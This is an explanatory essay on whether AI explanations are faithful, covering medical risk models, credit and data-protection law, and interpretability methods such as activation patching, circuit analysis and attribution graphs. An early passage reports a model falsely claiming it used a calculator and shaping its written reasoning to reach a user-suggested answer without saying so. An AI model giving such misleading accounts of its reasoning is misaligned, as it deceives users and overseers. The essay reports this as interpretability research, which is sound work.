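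Other models do not seem to add the way schools teach either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating this helix.

Changing the numbers in the question would not have exposed the mismatch, as long as both methods give the right sum. Someone who believed the model carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, so the explanation could score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure. The explanation correctly describes how the answer depends on the digits in the question, even though it misdescribes the steps in between. The same problem arose with the two loan programs that refused the same applicants but ran their checks differently.

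The Anthropic researchers also traced some of the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. When it found the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have, and the trace suggested that it was guessing. In another case, a user had suggested an answer, and the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to it. Such reasoning could pass Lanham and colleagues' tests, since the final answer may really depend on the written steps, but it does not disclose that the user's suggestion determined those steps. The traces are also incomplete explanations, because they capture only part of what the network computes.

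### Used silently or never consulted

When an explanation leaves out a cause, the transcript cannot show why. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the model may have generated its explanation from the answer alone, without using the sentence about the expert. Alternatively, the sentence may have affected the explanation without being mentioned, for example by changing which arguments the model gave. In the first case, asking the model to be more candid may achieve little. In the second, different instructions or training might get the model to mention the sentence.

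Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for signs that they used the expert's opinion when generating their explanations. In one model, a pattern of activations indicated very accurately which option the expert had named, and altering it changed the probabilities of the next word in the explanation. As a control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the record of which option the expert had named in each question and fitted a second pattern in the same way. Altering the second pattern produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the expert had said.

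Two other kinds of internal evidence also failed their checks in the three main models. A fourth model passed one check, but the alterations Eftekharizadeh compared in that model differed in size, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not show that the explanations used the expert's opinion. The opinion may have influenced them through a part of the network that the experiments did not alter.

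## Is stating reasons enough in medicine, credit and law?

A stated reason can be faithful and still be a bad guide to action. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the project's programs, which learned rules from the records that were simple enough for people to read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

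The rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that followed the program would have sent asthma patients home because of a low death rate that depended on intensive care.

Suppose a doctor had asked why the program gave one of these patients a low risk score. "Because he has asthma" would have been a faithful answer, since deleting asthma from his record would have raised the score. But the score estimated P(death | features) under the care hospitals were already giving. To decide whether to admit him, the doctor needs to compare P(death | features, do(send home)) with P(death | features, do(admit)). *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness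 in healthcare* (2023) identifies the right target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. That would remove the advantage intensive care gave asthma patients, but a single risk under equal care still doesn't show how much admission would help.

The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up features with fixed weights. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they judged the networks too risky for real patients. They were sure the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew several ways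 to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They worried about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 patients from the project with a model that is both readable and accurate. It has the form

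log-odds of death = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fᵢ is a graph of how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a similar map for a pair of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method whose models are much harder to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

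Because the terms add up, an expert can set the asthma term to zero and leave the others alone. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates this repair and calls it conservative, since asthma might well raise the risk. The correct value is hard to estimate from the records because they contain little about asthma patients who did not get intensive care. The graphs also don't show which other terms need repair. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because insurance and activity change at retirement, or perhaps because of some other variable. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the graphs causally, and point out that some would change if they added or removed a feature and retrained the model.

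In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### What different purposes require

People ask for explanations for several purposes, and a faithful reason is enough for only some of them.

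| Purpose | Is a faithful reason enough? | What else may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Often | Evidence that the reason is faithful |
| Changing one's situation | Rarely | Knowledge of how one's actions affect the features and the outcome |
| Catching errors | Sometimes | Tests on cases with known outcomes |
| Choosing a treatment | No | Evidence of what the treatment does for similar patients |
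| Assigning liability | In part | Evidence of what would have happened under a different decision |

If a bank refuses an applicant because her file wrongly records a default, she can contest the refusal once she learns that the program used this entry, even if she doesn't know why people default. That knowledge becomes relevant if the entry is correct and she argues that it is not a fair ground for refusal. Even then, the outcome may depend on whether the law allows lenders to use a feature that predicts default without causing it. An applicant who wants to change her situation needs to know more than which entries the program used, as the advice on savings and GitHub profiles showed.

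An explanation can reveal an error when the reason is obviously absurd. *Causality in Explainable AI*, published by CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, describes a program that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour. A tool for explaining image classifiers found that the program had used the patient's eyeball. Developers now often remove eyes and skulls from such images before training. A plausible reason is less useful. If a program warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and the tool names low blood pressure as the main factor, a clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool has only found that the program used the reading.

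To choose a treatment, a doctor mainly needs to know what it does, and a good trial can establish this without explaining how it works. Liability usually involves both the causes of the program's output and the causes of the harm. Suppose a hospital sends an asthma patient home on a program's advice and he dies. A faithful reason shows why the program gave him a low score, and the results of testing the program help determine whether the hospital was right to rely on it. But his family will usually also have to show that he would probably have lived if the hospital had admitted him, which is a counterfactual about his illness.

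### Readable models, tested models and causal models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but an imperfect one misdescribes the original in some cases, and a patient or defendant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also denies that readability usually reduces accuracy when the features are meaningful facts in a table. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

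The pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.857 is good evidence for Rudin's view, because it lost no accuracy and made the asthma problem visible. It also shows the limit of her proposal, because the doctors could see exactly how the model used asthma but had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to recognize that this was dangerous.

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also long used harmful treatments that were based on convincing theories. London concluded that requiring careful tests of a program's accuracy protects patients better than requiring an explanation of its outputs.

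The neural networks in the pneumonia project did well on tests of accuracy, but an AUC calculated from old records measures only how well a program predicts deaths under the old pattern of care. Their success is an obvious objection to London, but he can answer that he wants validation for a specific use, and that nobody had validated the networks for deciding whom to send home. This seems right, but the validation must measure what happens to patients when doctors follow the program's advice, as the trials of paracetamol measured what happens when patients take it.

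Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), object mainly to explanations of single cases. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, might highlight one area of a lung in an X-ray without showing what in that area the program used. A doctor tends to assume that the program used whatever she would have looked for herself, and is reassured without good reason. They still think explanations are useful for checking a program's overall behaviour, but for decisions about individual patients they recommend relying on thorough validation.

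Ghassemi also co-wrote the more recent sceptical paper by Afroogh and colleagues, who likewise prefer expert testing to explanation. They distinguish trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a record of good performance. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generate explanations. Hoffman found that most gave shallow explanations, and that the most helpful approach, letting users interact with a system and explore how it adapts, was the least used.

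Defenders of causal explanation object to certifying models by their performance on existing records. Binkyte and colleagues contrast ordinary accuracy with interventional accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts after someone changes part of the system that generates the data. The pneumonia networks would have failed by this standard as soon as hospitals began sending asthma patients home. Binkyte and colleagues want models to rely on the causes of an outcome, since these should remain predictive when other conditions change. In their view, a good explanation shows that the output responds to relevant changes and does not respond to irrelevant ones.

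This describes the goal well, but reaching it requires causal assumptions and experiments that earlier sections found to be scarce. As Caruana and colleagues note, hospitals can rarely randomise care just to collect better training data. Reading the model took little effort and revealed one dangerous pattern before it harmed anybody. Measuring the harm from patterns that did not look dangerous would have required a trial.

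### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. In other cases they also saw a program's predictions, and a random draw decided which clinicians saw heat maps meant to explain them.

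| Program | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

One of the biased programs overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps were supposed to help clinicians notice when a program was relying on something irrelevant. With the biased programs, they made a difference of 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that most of the harm from the biased programs remained when clinicians saw heat maps.

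The form of an explanation can affect how physicians use advice. In a 2024 study, Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated program. Some saw the relevant region marked on the X-ray, and others saw a typical example from another patient. Marking the region led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right, but it also made physicians more willing to trust the advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the false reassurance that Ghassemi and colleagues describe.

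Training clinicians to be critical may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians recommendations from a language model for six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial did not compare recommendations with and without explanations, so it does not show whether explanations help.

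None of these studies tested a readable model like the one for pneumonia. A clinician who reads "asthma lowers this patient's risk" can check that claim against what she knows about asthma, but a coloured patch on a lung image gives her no definite claim to check. The developers of the pneumonia model could also study each graph at length, whereas a clinician on a ward has to judge one patient quickly.

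### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Testing a program on old records has another weakness, because doctors who act on its outputs change the outcomes it was built to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital wants to treat fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

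In this invented example, the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for the others. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
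|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from patients who die better than before, because the hospital has made the patients with a bad prognosis worse off. Someone who monitored only the AUC would call the model a success. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

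A model can look worse after doctors make good decisions based on its predictions. Suppose no patients are receiving a drug that prevents heart attacks, and a model divides them into two equal groups with risks of 30% and 10%. Doctors then give the drug to the higher-risk group, cutting that group's risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 20% of all patients to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

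Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider calibration, which means that among patients given a predicted probability of 40%, about 40% have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails after the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients survive. Calibration also fails in the heart-attack example, where the change helped patients. They prove that a model calibrated on the historical data can remain calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, the treatment either stayed the same or has no effect. So a model that is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment has not improved any treatment decision.

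The proofs cover a simple setting with one two-valued feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanging mix of patients. In that setting, whether the AUC rises or falls shows whether a model did harm, provided one knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. This test would not apply to the pneumonia project, because hospitals were already treating different patients differently. More generally, accuracy before or after deployment still does not measure the effect of using a model.

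To measure that effect, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable because other policies may have changed at the same time. They also criticise American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI because the monitoring it calls for concentrates on predictive performance.

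Once doctors act on a prediction, the records may no longer show that it was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, which oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If that group includes people who have had stem-cell transplants, more of them will die. ECMO might later improve enough to save them, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives them the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In either case, if doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, his death does not show whether he would have survived with it.

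*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a bad outcome. This would help, but those doctors may have seen signs of strength that nobody recorded. Such signs would be a confounder, and a model trained on those patients could be too optimistic about others.

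### What the law asks for

The fullest recent ruling on a right to an explanation concerns a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the Austrian court suspected that the information was false.

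In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right as covering "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" excludes a reason that would justify the refusal but played no part in it. The court based this interpretation on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. It added that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible.

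According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the output, which Dun & Bradstreet could give without knowing why people fail to pay their phone bills. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The court or authority could then check explanations that the person cannot check alone.

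The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that the court limited this workaround in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

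Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The explanation covers what people did with the system's output as well as the program itself, but it still concerns the causes of the decision, not the causes of defaults or deaths.

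The date from which people can use this right is less clear. Flaxman and colleagues give it as August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests the original date still applies. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules on those systems apply.

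Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so this rule, too, requires causes of the decision.

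The interpretation allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or for all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. If people who just qualified average 35 and 40, her credit history is further below average, and the lender names it first. If all applicants average 35 and 50, the lender names her income first. Both answers lawfully describe the same score, but they would direct her attention to different parts of her finances.

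The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. The notice may list only "length of residence", and the lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A bank can therefore lawfully tell the woman who has moved three times that her time at her address counted against her, without finding out whether moving makes people default or whether insecure work causes both.

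## How can cause and effect be observed inside a neural network?

A lender can change the entries on a form to find out which ones affected a score, without looking inside its program. To learn how the program gets from the entries to the score, researchers have to change the activations in between.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that networks avoid what statisticians call the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Researchers can run a network on a sentence, record every activation, then run the same sentence again with one activation overwritten. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the change caused any difference in the output.

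### Why reading the activations is not enough

Researchers often begin by reading a network's activations without changing them. They train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a fact about the input from the activations in one layer. For example, a probe might use activations from a bank's network to predict whether an applicant rents her home. If the probe predicts this accurately, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

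Suppose two units, a and b, both copy the entry for renting, and the network computes its score as 40 + 20a + 0b. A probe could read the entry perfectly from b, yet changing b would not change the score. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network had already learned.

The activations may also share a cause with the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a chat model that refuses some requests. A probe may predict refusals accurately from one layer's activations, but an earlier layer might represent something else about the request that affects both those activations and the refusal, which would make it a confounder inside the network. If researchers overwrite the activations and the model refuses more often, they have found an effect, at least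 for the prompts they tested. They have not shown that the model produces refusals only this way, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about networks largely unverifiable. This seems too strong for claims about activations, which can be tested by changing the activations and rerunning the network, as they acknowledge in their refusal example. Their view is fairer for claims about concepts, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change to find out what a model would have done if it had recognised that a request was dangerous.

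### Switching a component off

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and see how the output changes. They have to replace the component's activation with some number, and their choice affects the result.

Suppose an activation is 8 for half of all inputs and 12 for the other half. A later unit subtracts 9 from it and replaces any negative result with zero.

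| Method | Value of the activation | What the later unit returns |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 8 or 12, depending on the input | 0 or 3, depending on the input |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 1 |
| Resampled ablation | 8 or 12, taken from another input at random | 0 or 3, whatever the input |

Zero ablation makes every input look like one from the first half. Mean ablation makes the later unit return 1, which it never does in normal use. Resampling uses only values that occur in normal use and breaks their link with the current input, but researchers have to average the results over many draws.

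*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components relied on the ablated component's usual average activation. The researchers used mean ablation instead, which let them choose what information to remove. Replacing a component's activation with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but different names removes information about which name the component carries, but preserves the fact that it carries a name.

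### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching compares two inputs instead of removing anything. Suppose the bank's network has two units that respond to m, the number of times an applicant has recently moved. Unit A outputs 4m, unit B outputs m − 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and the score is 40 + 2A + 3B.

1. In the clean run, the form shows three moves. A is 12, B is 2, and the score is 40 + 24 + 6 = 70.
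2. In the corrupted run, the form shows no moves. A and B are both 0, and the score is 40.
3. In the patched run, the form again shows no moves, but the researcher overwrites A with 12, its value in the clean run. The score is 40 + 24 + 0 = 64.

The share of the effect restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (64 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 80%.

Restoring B instead gives a score of 46, or 20% of the effect.

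The researcher can also run the experiment in the other direction, starting from the clean run and giving A its corrupted value of 0. The score then falls from 70 to 46, which is again 80% of the effect. The two directions agree here because the network simply adds the contributions of A and B.

Restoring and corrupting a unit can give different results in other networks. If either unit alone could produce the full score of 70, restoring one would recover the full score, but corrupting only one would change nothing. If the network needed both units, restoring one would change nothing, but corrupting one would remove the whole effect. Restoring therefore tests whether a component is enough to recover the effect when the rest of the run is corrupted, and corrupting tests whether the network needs that component when the rest is intact.

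### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues took the theory for such experiments from research on medical treatments. Suppose a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator, and a direct effect through everything else. In a network, the mediator can be a unit or a larger component.

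In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the prompt "The nurse said that". They measured gender bias as the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". The probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio was 13.1.

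Let x₀ be the original word and x₁ the new one, and let z₀ and z₁ be the mediator's values in the two runs. The effects, averaged over all prompts, are:

- total effect = E[ y(x₁, z₁) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1 ]
- natural direct effect = E[ y(x₁, z₀) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1 ]
- natural indirect effect = E[ y(x₀, z₁) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1 ]

For the nurse prompt alone, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt and patch in the mediator's activation from the run with "man". To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the mediator at its value from the "nurse" run. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because the mediator can interact with other components. In GPT-2 they nearly did, which surprised Vig and colleagues.

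GPT-2 is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds two contributions to that list:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

Here h is the list for token i after layer l. The term a comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's list separately.

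GPT-2 small, the smallest standard version of GPT-2, has 144 attention heads. Vig and colleagues tested them on prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Patching only 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, cancelling part of what the rest contributed. The total effect was 0.25 in the trained network and 0.07 in an untrained copy, so most of the bias came from training.

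### A circuit that completes a sentence

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The measure of success was the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of more than 100,000 sentences.

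Patching a head normally changes every later component that depends on it, so it doesn't show which ones the head affects directly. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes the head's contribution only along chosen routes. They started from the output and worked backwards, using replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

- They patched each head's direct route to the output. Three heads in late layers caused the largest drops. These heads attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.
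- They then patched the routes from earlier heads to the part of the name movers that determines where they attend. Four heads mattered most. With these four patched, the name movers paid more attention to "John", so their normal job is to steer attention away from the repeated name.
- Finally, they looked for the heads that supply those four with information about the repetition. Some of them match the second "John" directly to the first. Others find the first "John" through the token that follows it.

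The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and some of these heads make the correct answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining network kept 87% of the original logit difference. They left the feed-forward layers intact in this test, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first are removed.

A circuit can keep 87% of the logit difference and still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads took over their function. In the hardest test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect.

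The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

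### Where a model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studies how a model recalls facts by using patching to restore an answer that noise has disrupted. The method, called causal tracing, first runs GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run, and the later layers then compute as usual.

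Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. That state combines contributions from attention and from feed-forward layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored each separately. At that token, the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

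"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. The paper tests this with a method called ROME, which alters the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so changing the answer is weak evidence about where the model had stored the old one.

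Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection directly. If causal tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several different layers. They scored each edit by

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

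which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the false answer.

Tracing did not predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict at most layers. However, Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success.

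These results are compatible with the patching measurements. Restoring an activation shows that, in this run, information passing through that point can bring back the answer. Changing a weight is a different intervention, and it can override a fact even in a layer where the model does not store it. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where information is, but not a guide to which layer to edit.

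### Replacing neurons with readable features

Attention heads and whole layers are hard to interpret because they are large and do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons are often no easier, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

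A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this. Researchers train it to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, and penalise it for using many features at once. They then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A label may predict when the feature will be active, but Joshi and colleagues classify this as evidence of association, which does not establish what the feature does. The list of features is also not unique. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

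Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, use a related device called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into a feed-forward layer and predicts what comes out, so it can replace the layer. With x for the state of the network at layer ℓ, the features' activations are

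a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where W_enc^ℓ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and of every later one:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′), summed over the layers ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ.

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, again with a penalty for using many features.

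This produces a replacement model, in which features replace the feed-forward layers and the attention layers are unchanged. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term wherever the features fail to match the original, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The error terms guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

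In this corrected substitute, the researchers measure how much each feature contributes directly to each later one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the weight that connects them, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers usually keep about a tenth of the points. They estimate that this reduces the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%.

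### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

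The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state, because this result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

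Interventions can also show when a component affects the output. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only if the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

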